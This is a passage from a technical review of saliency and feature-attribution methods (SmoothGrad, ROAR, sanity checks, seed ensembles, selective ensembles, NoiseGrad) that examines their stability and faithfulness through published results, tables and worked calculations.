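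A third approach is to change the model. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) inserts a Gaussian filter into an intermediate layer of an image classifier to blur its feature maps across neighbouring positions. The network is then trained adversarially, on images with small perturbations chosen to cause mistakes. Adversarial training alone gave sparser maps that were more stable when the input changed, but the explanations could still shift when the prediction stayed the same and the scores barely moved. The filter was meant to correct this. Participants in a 65-person study perceived the smoothed maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, but their judgements don't show whether the maps are accurate.

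Unlike averaging after the fact, this approach in principle avoids the smoothing bias of the ramp example. The smoothing is part of the network that makes the predictions, so the network's raw gradient is the exact gradient of the deployed model. However, the approach requires training and deploying a different model, so it does not help someone who needs to explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

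## What input smoothing does to stability and faithfulness

Adding more noise usually makes the maps of separately trained networks more alike, but it also moves each map further from its own network's raw gradient. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Zhuorui Ye and Farzan Farnia give a bound for each effect and report experiments on image classifiers. Their results depend on how they define stability and fidelity.

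### Stability when the training data change

Ye and Farnia define stability by exchanging a single training example. Let $\phi_S(x)$ be the map for input $x$ after training on a set $S$ of $n$ examples, and let $\bar\phi(x)$ be the average map over all training sets of that size. The stability error is

$$\epsilon_{\text{stab}} = \sup_{S,S',x}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\phi_S(x)-\bar\phi(x)\| - \|\phi_{S'}(x)-\bar\phi(x)\|\Big],$$

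where $S$ and $S'$ differ in one example and the expectation covers the randomness of training. If the error is small, no single example can push the map much further from the average.

The proof has two steps. It bounds how far the weights of the two networks drift apart during training, and then how much the map can change for a given change in the weights. Smoothing helps only with the step from weights to map. A raw gradient can jump when the weights move slightly, because a ReLU's slope jumps, so the bound for the raw gradient assumes a smoother activation function. By Stein's lemma, the SmoothGrad map is an average of the network's outputs multiplied by the noise, and outputs change gradually with the weights. The resulting bound is

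$$\epsilon_{\text{stab}}(\text{SmoothGrad}) \le B\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(1+\beta c)},$$

where $B$ is the bound for the raw gradient, which shrinks roughly as $1/n$, and $a$ depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change, and $c$ limits the step size, which may be at most $c/t$ at training step $t$.

In their introduction, Ye and Farnia describe this as an improvement by a factor of $1/\sigma$, which overstates it. If $\beta c = 1$, halving the bound takes four times as much noise. For noise below $a$, the bound is worse than the one for the raw gradient, even though SmoothGrad approaches the raw gradient as the noise goes to zero. The theory also fits the experiments only loosely. On ImageNet, they kept the step size constant for 30 epochs at a time, which makes $c$ very large and the exponent close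 to zero, so the bound would barely depend on the noise.

For Integrated Gradients without smoothing, the bound is $2CB$, where $C$ is the largest allowed length of an input vector. Averaging along the path from the baseline gives no better guarantee than the raw gradient, because the method then multiplies the average by the input's distance from the baseline. All of these bounds are upper limits, so a method with a smaller bound doesn't necessarily produce more stable maps in practice.

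The experiments are stronger evidence. Retraining a network for every exchanged example would have taken too much compute, so Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on disjoint sets of images and measured the average distance between their maps. The distance fell steadily as the noise increased, for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Part of that fall may come from scale, because averaging gradients that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, and two short vectors are close together even if they highlight different pixels.

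The overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels does not have this problem. The table gives this overlap as a Jaccard index, along with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The smoothed maps used 100 samples with noise of 15% of the pixel range, and the scores are averages over 512 ImageNet test images.

| Networks compared | SSIM, raw gradient | SSIM, SmoothGrad | Top-500 overlap, raw gradient | Top-500 overlap, SmoothGrad |
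|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, disjoint sets of 500,000 images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Swin-T is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network. Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap or better in every row, so the effect is not limited to older convolutional networks. Agreement remained low, however. An index of 0.122 means that the two networks shared about 109 of their top 500 pixels, compared with about 57 without smoothing and about 5 by chance. SmoothGrad therefore leaves most of the disagreement between trained networks, as Ley and colleagues also found for tabular data.

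Smoothing did not always improve SSIM. For Integrated Gradients on Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, it lowered SSIM from 0.268 to 0.242. For Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heat maps from a network's last convolutional layer, SSIM fell from 0.872 to 0.846. Ye and Farnia attribute the Grad-CAM result to cases where the noise changed one network's map a lot and the other's hardly at all.

### Fidelity to the raw gradient

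Ye and Farnia define the fidelity error as the largest expected distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps of the same network. They prove that this error is at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt d$ for gradients, where $\Lambda$ depends on the weight matrices and $d$ is the number of input values. The upper bound for smoothed Integrated Gradients is $3C+1$ times larger.

The bound is too loose to be useful for photographs. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and noise of 0.15, $\sigma\sqrt d$ is about 58 for a 224-by-224 colour image. If the norm limit of every layer is at least 1, an assumption used elsewhere in the proofs, the bound is at least 58 times the largest possible gradient length, but two gradients can differ by at most twice that length. In the experiments, though, the measured fidelity error rose steadily with the noise on both datasets.

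Distance from the raw gradient may not be an error. Ye and Farnia say in a footnote that fidelity means faithfulness to the original map, and in an appendix they treat the unsmoothed map as the ground truth. But an explanation is usually called faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, and the raw gradient describes only the model's response to a vanishingly small change in the input.

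At $x=0$, the wavy function of the previous section has a raw gradient of 6 and a blurred slope of 1, so the fidelity error is 5. If $x$ increases by 0.001, the output rises by 0.0060. The raw gradient predicts this rise, while the blurred slope predicts only 0.0010. For random steps with a standard deviation of 0.1, the blurred slope is more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.07 compared with 0.50 for the raw gradient.

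This reversal is general because SmoothGrad's limit is the linear fit that predicts the outputs over the neighbourhood with the smallest mean squared error. Whether accuracy at the point or around it matters depends on the use.

Ye and Farnia recommend high fidelity for debugging a misclassification and high stability for discovering patterns in data. That advice is sensible for small noise levels, but stability is necessary, not sufficient, for discovery. For example, a filter that marks the edges in a photograph has zero stability error because it ignores the network.

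### Stability when the input changes

Earlier work considered small changes to the input, with the network held fixed. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Sushant Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation method robust if its explanations of two inputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. They prove this for SmoothGrad with the constant $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the largest gradient of the model. SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same scores, so the result also holds for C-LIME. It was the first robustness proof for a version of LIME.

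The bound $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the largest gradient norm, is too small. For $f(x) = |x|$, $G$ is 1, so the bound is $0.5/\sigma$, but the slope of the smoothed function changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero. Ye and Farnia later derived a bound of $G/\sigma$, which covers this case. Their result supports the claim that smoothing makes explanations robust, but with a bound twice as large.

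Agarwal and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data, on 10,503 Polish companies (predicting bankruptcy from 15 features) and on 12,330 online shopping sessions. For each test case they created ten neighbours by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. This change approached zero as the number of samples grew, and SmoothGrad levelled off at around 200 samples. The two methods gave nearly the same scores from about 100 samples onwards.

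These were easy conditions. The networks had only ten units per hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The features were scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the explanations used noise of the same size, so each local neighbourhood was about as wide as the whole dataset. Two nearby inputs therefore had nearly the same neighbourhood, and their explanations could hardly differ. When the team reduced this noise on the bankruptcy data, the explanations became robust with fewer samples. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the limit of infinitely many samples. With few samples, a wide neighbourhood brings more explainer noise.

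The study did not measure faithfulness, and readers have sometimes applied its equivalence result too broadly. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, infers that the choice between perturbation and gradient methods is not meaningful on average. But the theorem covers only C-LIME and SmoothGrad, with the same Gaussian noise and many samples. It does not cover SHAP, or LIME as most people run it.

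### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to measure whether an attribution identifies the pixels that matter. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels lowers accuracy, the cause could be the lost information or the damaged images being unlike the training images. Replacing a random 90% of pixels with a constant colour cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 64%, so most of the drop came from the mismatch with the training images.

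Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore works as follows:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with one attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their test accuracy.

Lower accuracy means the method was better at finding the informative pixels. The experiments used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), with random scores and an edge filter as controls. The averaging methods used 15 noisy copies.

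Raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation generally did no better than random scores. Plain SmoothGrad did worse than the single gradient, while taking 15 times as much computation. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues concluded that only some ways of averaging help, and they left the reason to future work.

Their own results suggest one. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better. The table shows the accuracy of networks that saw only the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring 10% of pixels. On the full images, accuracy was 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food-101.

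| Scores from | Birdsnap, highest 10% kept | Birdsnap, lowest 10% kept | Food-101, highest 10% kept | Food-101, lowest 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2 | 38.1 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| Raw gradient | 57.5 | 56.1 | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.6 | 65.0 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 55.3 | 12.4 | 73.1 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 55.0 | 9.2 | 74.2 | 15.7 |

For SmoothGrad, the highest- and lowest-ranked tenths of pixels were equally informative, and either one alone gave nearly full accuracy. This is hard to explain if the scores rank pixels from important to unimportant, but it makes sense if the ranking kept the sign, because the lowest tenth would then contain the pixels with the most strongly negative gradients, which also matter to the network. In the same study, squaring a single gradient, which discards its sign, moved it from worse than random to slightly better than random.

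The comparison between plain and squared SmoothGrad therefore mixes the effect of the sign with that of averaging. It lacks a control that removes the sign after averaging, which is how Smilkov and colleagues displayed their maps of photographs. On the reverse test, plain SmoothGrad had the highest accuracy of the five rows on both datasets. The team dismissed this test as poor at distinguishing methods because most scored within a narrow range, although the results on Birdsnap with a tenth of the pixels kept run from 37 to 65%.

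Later papers confirmed some of the results and questioned the benchmark. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reran the benchmark on CIFAR-10 and again found that Integrated Gradients did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same on CIFAR-10, where accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients. Both papers used much smaller images than the original study.

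*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) objects that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network a new cue. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole has the shape of a bird. The retrained network can learn from that shape, and an accurate method would then get a bad score.

The benchmark may also favour smooth maps simply because they are smooth. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing scattered pixels destroys far less information than removing a solid patch. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* tested a similar suspicion by blurring the maps of its own method, InputIBA, which brought its score level with Grad-CAM's. The blurring changed only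 the finished map and used no further information from the network.

Finally, ROAR scores a method by training new networks, so it measures how much information about the label the pixels carry. This is closer to explaining the relationship in the data than to explaining one deployed model. VarGrad is among the best methods on this benchmark even though it ignores a linear model's weights. A good ROAR score therefore does not show that an attribution describes the model it came from.

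### Randomizing the weights

A weaker requirement is that an explanation should depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on pictures of digits and clothing.

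Raw gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests, but maps from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights were randomized. SmoothGrad's maps, like those of the raw gradient, changed substantially when the model was trained on shuffled labels. For a linear model, SmoothGrad returns exactly the weights, so its map changes whenever they do.

For Integrated Gradients, the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several more layers were randomized. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the photograph still appears in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

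Later papers summarize the SmoothGrad result in opposite ways. Agarwal and colleagues cite the checks as showing that SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM may be unfaithful, which contradicts the reported result for Grad-CAM. Ye and Farnia write that SmoothGrad passes and describe the effect of the noise level on the checks as an open question. Their reading is closer to the evidence, though the original list of methods that pass includes only raw gradients and Grad-CAM.

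*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified responded to random weights. It also suggested that randomizing the weights makes the network's function less smooth, which makes the gradients noisier. If so, a map can change just because it has become noisier.

The checks have since become standard in evaluation. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight check to HiT, a transformer that produces its own saliency maps. Randomizing the weights changed the maps greatly, which supports HiT's built-in maps but has no bearing on SmoothGrad.

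Passing the checks is modest evidence, because a method that gave each pixel an arbitrary number computed from the weights would also pass. The checks can expose a method that ignores the model, such as the perfectly stable edge filter, but they can't show that the remaining methods describe the model correctly.

### Maps that match expectations

The edge filter also casts doubt on the original case for SmoothGrad, which was that its maps looked cleaner and concentrated on the object. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They describe a risk of confirmation bias, since a viewer who sees the outline of a bird may take it as the reason for the prediction "bird".

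They also explain why, in a network with one layer of 3-by-3 filters, the map traces edges even if the filter is random. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is constant in uniform regions and changes at edges. Their demonstration included SmoothGrad.

The objection does not show that SmoothGrad's maps are wrong. SmoothGrad estimates a mathematically defined quantity, the gradient of the blurred model, which does not depend on anyone's taste. The doubled overlap between separately trained networks is also a numerical result that does not depend on a viewer's judgment. But a cleaner look adds nothing to this evidence. Hooker and colleagues remark that people often prefer averaged maps because they seem less noisy. On their benchmark, the cleaner map from plain SmoothGrad scored below the raw gradient, although the treatment of signs weakens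 that comparison.

Judging maps by appearance does the most harm when the model is at fault. Suppose a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them. An accurate map would highlight the water, and a judge expecting to see the boat would mark it down as noisy or diffuse. Galinkin repeats a related concern from earlier work, that when many models perform about equally well, developers may choose among them by how pleasing their explanations look.

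## Averaging over retrained models and their close variants

SmoothGrad makes a gradient depend less on the exact position of the input, but it works on one trained model at a time. With enough noisy copies of the input, its scores approach the gradient of a blurred version of that model, and a model trained with another seed has a different blurred version. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the vector of weights. If one training run gives income a weight of 1.0 and another gives it 0.4, SmoothGrad returns 1.0 for the first model and 0.4 for the second, at any noise level and with any number of samples.

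Input noise removes only the fine ripples that differ between networks. That probably explains why smoothing doubled the top-500 overlap between separately trained ImageNet classifiers in the previous section, but only to about 0.12.

To average training noise away, one has to sample it:

1. Train $M$ models with the same recipe but a different random seed for each.
2. Compute the attribution of each model for the same input and the same output.
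3. Average the $M$ scores for each feature.

In the linear example, the average of the two models is 0.7. Some teams average the predictions first and then explain the combined model, which changes the result for some attribution methods but not others.

### The variance of the average and its floor

The formula from the first section for averages of correlated runs applies here, with $s^2$ for the variance of one model's score for a feature and $r$ for the correlation between the scores of any two models. It holds because the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs. With $M$ models there are $M(M-1)$ ordered pairs, each with covariance $rs^2$, so

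$$\mathrm{Var}\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m\Big] = \frac{1}{M^2}\Big(Ms^2 + M(M-1)\,rs^2\Big) = s^2\Big(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\Big).$$

If $r$ is 0.3, averaging 5 models reduces the variance to 44% of $s^2$ and averaging 20 reduces it to 33.5%, but no number of models brings it below 30%.

The value of $r$ depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Write the score from model $m$ as

$$\phi_m = \mu + a + b_m,$$

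where $a$ is the effect of everything the models have in common, such as the training data, the architecture and the learning rate, and $b_m$ is the effect of the model's own seed. Then $r = \mathrm{Var}(a)/s^2$.

If the target is the training procedure on this dataset, $a$ is part of the target, the models are independent draws, and the noise from seeds shrinks towards zero as $1/M$. If the target is the relationship in the data, $a$ is error. Another sample of the data would have produced a different $a$, but all $M$ models share the same $a$, so averaging over more seeds does not reduce its variance.

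Two teams that each average a hundred models trained on the same dataset will therefore get nearly the same explanation whether $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is small or large. To estimate $\mathrm{Var}(a)$, one has to vary what was held fixed, for example by refitting on resampled data or with other architectures, or approximate it, as Golchian and Wright's correction does.

### Thirty image classifiers from one recipe

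Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured training noise in image classifiers. They were motivated by scientific uses of attributions, such as finding which features of a tissue image predict a tumour's response to treatment. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. The copies differed in their random initial weights and batch order, and their validation accuracy ranged only from 87.4% to 89.1%.

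For every validation image, the team computed the mean map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. They then divided the length of one vector by the length of the other:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}.$$

For raw gradients, ResNet18 had an average ratio of 0.589 on these photographs and 0.555 on CIFAR-10. With VGG19 and the deeper ResNet101 included, the ratios ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, so even at the highest ratio the noise was 70% larger than the signal. The ratio also gives a rough estimate of how similar two networks' maps are. The expected cosine similarity of two independent maps is about $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$, or 0.26 at a ratio of 0.59, where 1 means that the maps point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated.

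The ratio varied between classes, but Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between it and prediction quality. In some images the highlighted area moved almost entirely. One network's map of a golf ball barely overlapped the mean map, although the team hand-picked that example for its variability.

The next table gives the ratios for other attribution methods with ResNet18 on the ImageNet classes. The last column applies the calculation explained below.

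| Attribution method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Models needed for a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 168 |
| Raw gradient | 0.589 | 72 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.681 | 54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 52 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 25 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 18 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.363 | 4 to 5 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients made almost no difference here (0.681 against 0.695). On CIFAR-10 it raised the ratio from 0.742 to 0.789 for ResNet18 and from 0.744 to 0.878 for ResNet101, both still below 1. The team evaluated SmoothGrad on only 50 images per dataset, so small differences mean little. The SHAP and LIME figures probably also include some explainer noise.

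A high ratio does not make a method better, since an edge filter would have an infinite ratio. Woerl and colleagues also point out that SHAP's ratio might be low because SHAP is precise. If networks rely on different features, a method that describes each network accurately will vary more than one that doesn't.

### Depth, width and initial weights

To see which design choices make gradients noisy, the team trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The networks had one to four convolutional layers with 4 to 128 channels per layer, and the team trained 20 copies of each design.

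The ratio fell with depth and rose with width, roughly in proportion to the square root of the width. Woerl and colleagues attribute the rise to averaging over more parallel paths inside the network. Nonlinearity had the largest effect. Adding either ReLUs or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, lowered the ratio sharply, and the purely linear networks with one or two layers had by far the best ratios. Smoother activation functions in VGG19 made little difference, as did replacing batch normalization (0.694) with instance normalization (0.702) in ResNet18.

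Another experiment gave every ResNet18 the same initial weights, so that only the randomness of the optimization remained. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, and the maps still varied visibly in which parts of the image they highlighted. The rise overstates how much noise the initial weights cause, because fixing them also adds their influence to the mean map. Let $V_I$ be the variance that the initial weights alone determine and $V_O$ the rest. Then

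$$0.694^2 \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{V_I + V_O}, \qquad 0.830^2 \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2 + V_I}{V_O}.$$

Solving these equations gives a $V_I$ of about 12% of the total variance. This estimate is rough because the published ratios are averages over images and the fixed initial weights were presumably drawn only once.

The same 12% is the correlation $r$ between networks that start from the same weights, which gives an example of the floor. If a team averages networks that share initial weights to estimate the average over all initializations, the ratio cannot exceed $0.694/\sqrt{0.12}$, or about 2. Using the same initial weights every time to make an experiment reproducible therefore loses much of the benefit of averaging, even with thousands of networks.

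### How many models an average needs

With independent models, the noise in the average falls as $1/\sqrt M$, so the ratio grows as $\sqrt M$. To get from a single-model ratio of $q$ to a target ratio of $T$ takes

$$M = \left(\frac{T}{q}\right)^2$$

models. From 0.59 to 5 takes $(5/0.59)^2 \approx 72$. At a ratio of 5, the noise is a fifth as large as the signal, and two such averages would have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Thirty networks reach a ratio of 3.2 and fifty reach 4.2.

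With 30 to 50 networks, most of Woerl and colleagues' ratios are well above 1. They write that all of them are, but SHAP with VGG19 on CIFAR-10 starts at 0.252 and reaches only 1.4 with 30 networks and 1.8 with 50.

I would not read the figure of 72 as precise, because ResNet18's ratio varied across the paper's own experiments. It was 0.59 in the main experiment, 0.694 in the comparison of initial weights, and 0.79 with plain stochastic gradient descent and a different learning-rate schedule. The last two ratios would require 52 and 40 networks. The estimate of 72 is also slightly low, since a mean over 30 networks still contains a thirtieth of the noise variance, which inflates the measured signal. Correcting for this lowers the ratio of 0.59 to about 0.56 and raises the requirement to 79 networks.

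The formula also assumes that the models are independent draws for the question at hand. If they have a correlation of $r$, the ratio cannot exceed $q/\sqrt r$, however many models are averaged. With $q = 0.59$, a correlation of 1.4% keeps the ratio below 5. The correlation could easily be higher than that when a researcher wants to learn about the data in general but trains every network on one dataset.

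Ranking features can require more models than the overall ratio suggests, because the order of two features depends on the gap between their scores. Suppose the average gap between the fifth and sixth features is a fifth of the gap's standard deviation across models. If the gap varies normally, a single model puts the two in the wrong order 42% of the time. Averaging 20 models reduces this to 19%, and averaging 72 reduces it to 4.5%. Features with nearly equal scores may keep swapping places in any ensemble of practical size.

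On the large tabular datasets that Hwang and colleagues studied, the background sample generally mattered more than the model seed, so enlarging the background first may improve explanations with less computation than another round of training.

### Ensembles that abstain

Retrained models can differ in their predictions as well as their explanations. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) begin by proving that agreement on the label guarantees very little about the gradient. They take any classifier and any unrelated, bounded function $g$. Wherever the classifier predicts "approve", they add a constant to $g$ that makes it positive, and wherever it predicts "refuse", they subtract a constant that makes it negative. Constants don't change gradients, so the new classifier has the original's labels and the gradients of $g$, except in a thin band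 along the decision boundary, where they scale the output down to zero to keep it continuous.

The theorem only requires two models to predict the same labels, and the gradients of models that also give similar probabilities can differ less. Still, the team found large differences in practice. They trained 500 networks with different seeds on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets, then compared the networks' raw gradients for the same input. As a baseline, they compared one network's gradients for two randomly chosen inputs.

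On German Credit, two networks shared 27% of their top five features for the same applicant, while one network's top five features for two random applicants overlapped by 20%. On a dataset of brain recordings from seizure patients, the figures were 12% and 14%, so two networks' explanations of the same recording were no more alike than one network's explanations of two unrelated recordings. Explanations were much more stable on other datasets. On census income data, the networks shared 83% of their top five features, against a baseline of 46%.

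A selective ensemble makes predictions by a vote that can end in no decision:

1. Train $n$ models with independent seeds and count their predicted labels for the input.
2. Take the vote counts of the two most common labels.
3. Run a two-sided binomial test of whether these counts could come from a fair coin.
4. Return the leading label if the p-value is at most $\alpha$, and abstain otherwise.

The target is the label that models trained with the same procedure would predict most often over all possible seeds. Black and colleagues prove that the ensemble returns a different label with probability at most $\alpha$, which they set to 0.05 in the main experiments.

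Five models are too few for this test because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$. An ensemble of five therefore always abstains, so the paper's finding that ensembles of this size never disagree is trivial. Six is the smallest size that can return a prediction. The table shows the number of votes needed for a prediction when there are two labels, and the results on two datasets. Disagreement is the share of test cases on which at least two of 24 ordinary ensembles, which never abstain, predicted different labels.

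| Models | Votes needed | German Credit, disagreement | German Credit, abstention | Census income, disagreement | Census income, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 57.0% | – | 8.7% | – |
| 5 | impossible | 30.5% | 100% | 4.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 23.4% | 29.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 15 | 12 | 18.5% | 20.5% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 15.5% | 16.5% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

Ordinary averaging over 20 models cut the disagreement to about a quarter of its single-model level. Selective ensembles never disagreed on any of the seven datasets when both made a prediction, but one can still abstain where another predicts. On German Credit, selective ensembles of 20 models abstained more often for younger applicants (20.5%) than for older ones (13.0%).

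For explanations, Black and colleagues average the members' gradients for the majority label. They report that ensembling roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures, and that agreement grew linearly with the number of models. Linear growth cannot continue for long, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. If two independently trained models have a correlation of $c$ across features, two averages of $M$ models each should have a correlation of about

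$$\frac{Mc}{1 + (M-1)c}.$$

On German Credit, where $c$ was 0.28, this predicts 0.66 for ensembles of 5, 0.80 for 10 and 0.89 for 20. Most of the gain comes from the first few models.

Abstaining further raised the agreement between attributions, especially on German Credit. Much of that gain may be a selection effect, since dropping the least stable cases improves the average without changing the remaining explanations. The vote also measures only agreement on the label. By the team's theorem, models can vote unanimously even when their gradients are unrelated, so an applicant can receive a confident prediction with an unstable explanation. A test of explanation stability would have to compare the attributions.

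### Adding noise to the weights

Training dozens of networks is expensive, and several methods try to get similar variation from fewer. NoiseGrad, which Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) introduced in *NoiseGrad*, needs only one trained network. It multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1 and averages the attributions of the resulting networks:

$$\phi^{\text{NG}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi\big(x;\, W\cdot\eta_m\big), \qquad \eta_m \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2 I).$$

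Here $W$ denotes the trained weights and $\phi(x; W)$ is the attribution from the network with those weights. FusionGrad also adds Gaussian noise to the input and averages over both sources of noise.

Bykov and colleagues present the noise as a crude approximation of a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all the weight settings that fit the data. They recommend increasing the noise until the network loses about 5% of its accuracy above chance, so a ten-class network with 90% accuracy would drop to 86%. For FusionGrad, they halve both noise levels and find ten samples of each kind sufficient.

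The methods were tested on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs. The photograph is unrelated to the digit, so an accurate map should concentrate on the digit. The results below are averages over 256 test images. Localization is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall inside a box around the digit, which would be 0.25 for random scores. Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores of a set of pixels and the drop in the output when those pixels turn black. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the input changes slightly, so lower is better.

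| Method | Localization | Faithfulness | Sensitivity to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

The clearest gain is in sensitivity, where FusionGrad's score is a fifth of the raw gradient's. The improvement in faithfulness is small compared with the variation between images (standard deviation about 0.15). None of these scores comes from comparing separately trained networks, so they do not show that NoiseGrad reduces training noise.

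The linear example suggests that it may not. The random factors have a mean of 1, so the perturbed weights average to the original weight. NoiseGrad therefore returns 1.0 for the first linear model and 0.4 for the second, just as SmoothGrad does. In a nonlinear network, the noise also changes which units are active, so the average can differ from the raw gradient.

However, the samples all stay close to one solution. A weight of zero stays at zero. With a noise level of 0.4, the highest value in the range that worked best on the digit images, a positive weight becomes negative in only about 0.6% of draws. NoiseGrad does not sample the distant solutions that another seed might have reached, or capture the effects of different training data or a different architecture.

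### Perturbed models and low-loss paths

Ley and colleagues tested a similar idea on retrained networks. From the 1,000 networks they had trained on each financial dataset, they drew 50 non-overlapping groups of up to 20, built one ensemble from each group, and compared the explanations of all 1,225 pairs of ensembles. Plain averaging made the explanations more consistent, but only gradually as the ensembles grew. On the payment-delinquency data, the median chance that two ensembles gave a person the same top five features with the same signs rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20.

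Their first substitute for more training adds Gaussian noise to one layer of each trained network, typically 50 times, and averages the perturbed copies. Noise in the first layer helped most, and noise in deeper layers did not help on most datasets. On the home-equity data, perturbing the first layer's biases 20 times raised the sign agreement between single networks from about 0.62 to 0.74, with almost no loss of accuracy.

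Part of this gain probably comes from smoothing. The first layer computes $Wx + b$, so noise in the bias $b$ shifts the inputs to the ReLUs much as noise in $x$ would, and blurs the same jumps in the gradient. Averaging over more copies of one network, like averaging repeated explainer runs on one model, cannot remove the differences between networks. Blurring can reduce those differences, but Ley and colleagues found that with too much of it, agreement could keep rising while accuracy fell.

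The second substitute uses mode connectivity, the finding that a path of nearly constant loss often joins two separately trained networks. The team used a curve between the weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$:

$$w(t) = (1-t)^2\omega_1 + 2t(1-t)\theta + t^2\omega_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Training adjusts the control point $\theta$ so that networks along the curve perform well. Drawing random values of $t$ then gives additional networks with little extra computation. Training the endpoints together with the curve saved computation, and the resulting endpoints lay close in weight space to networks trained in the ordinary way. A combined method draws networks from the curve and perturbs each one.

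The table gives the share of cases in which two ensembles, each built from four trained networks, had the same top five SmoothGrad features with the same signs.

| Dataset | Single network | Plain ensemble | Perturbed | Paths | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 6% | 25% | 43% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit | 1% | 9% | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| Census income | 29% | 48% | 54% | 53% | 61% |
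| Credit-card default | 0% | 4% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Payment delinquency | 57% | 75% | 76% | 82% | 83% |

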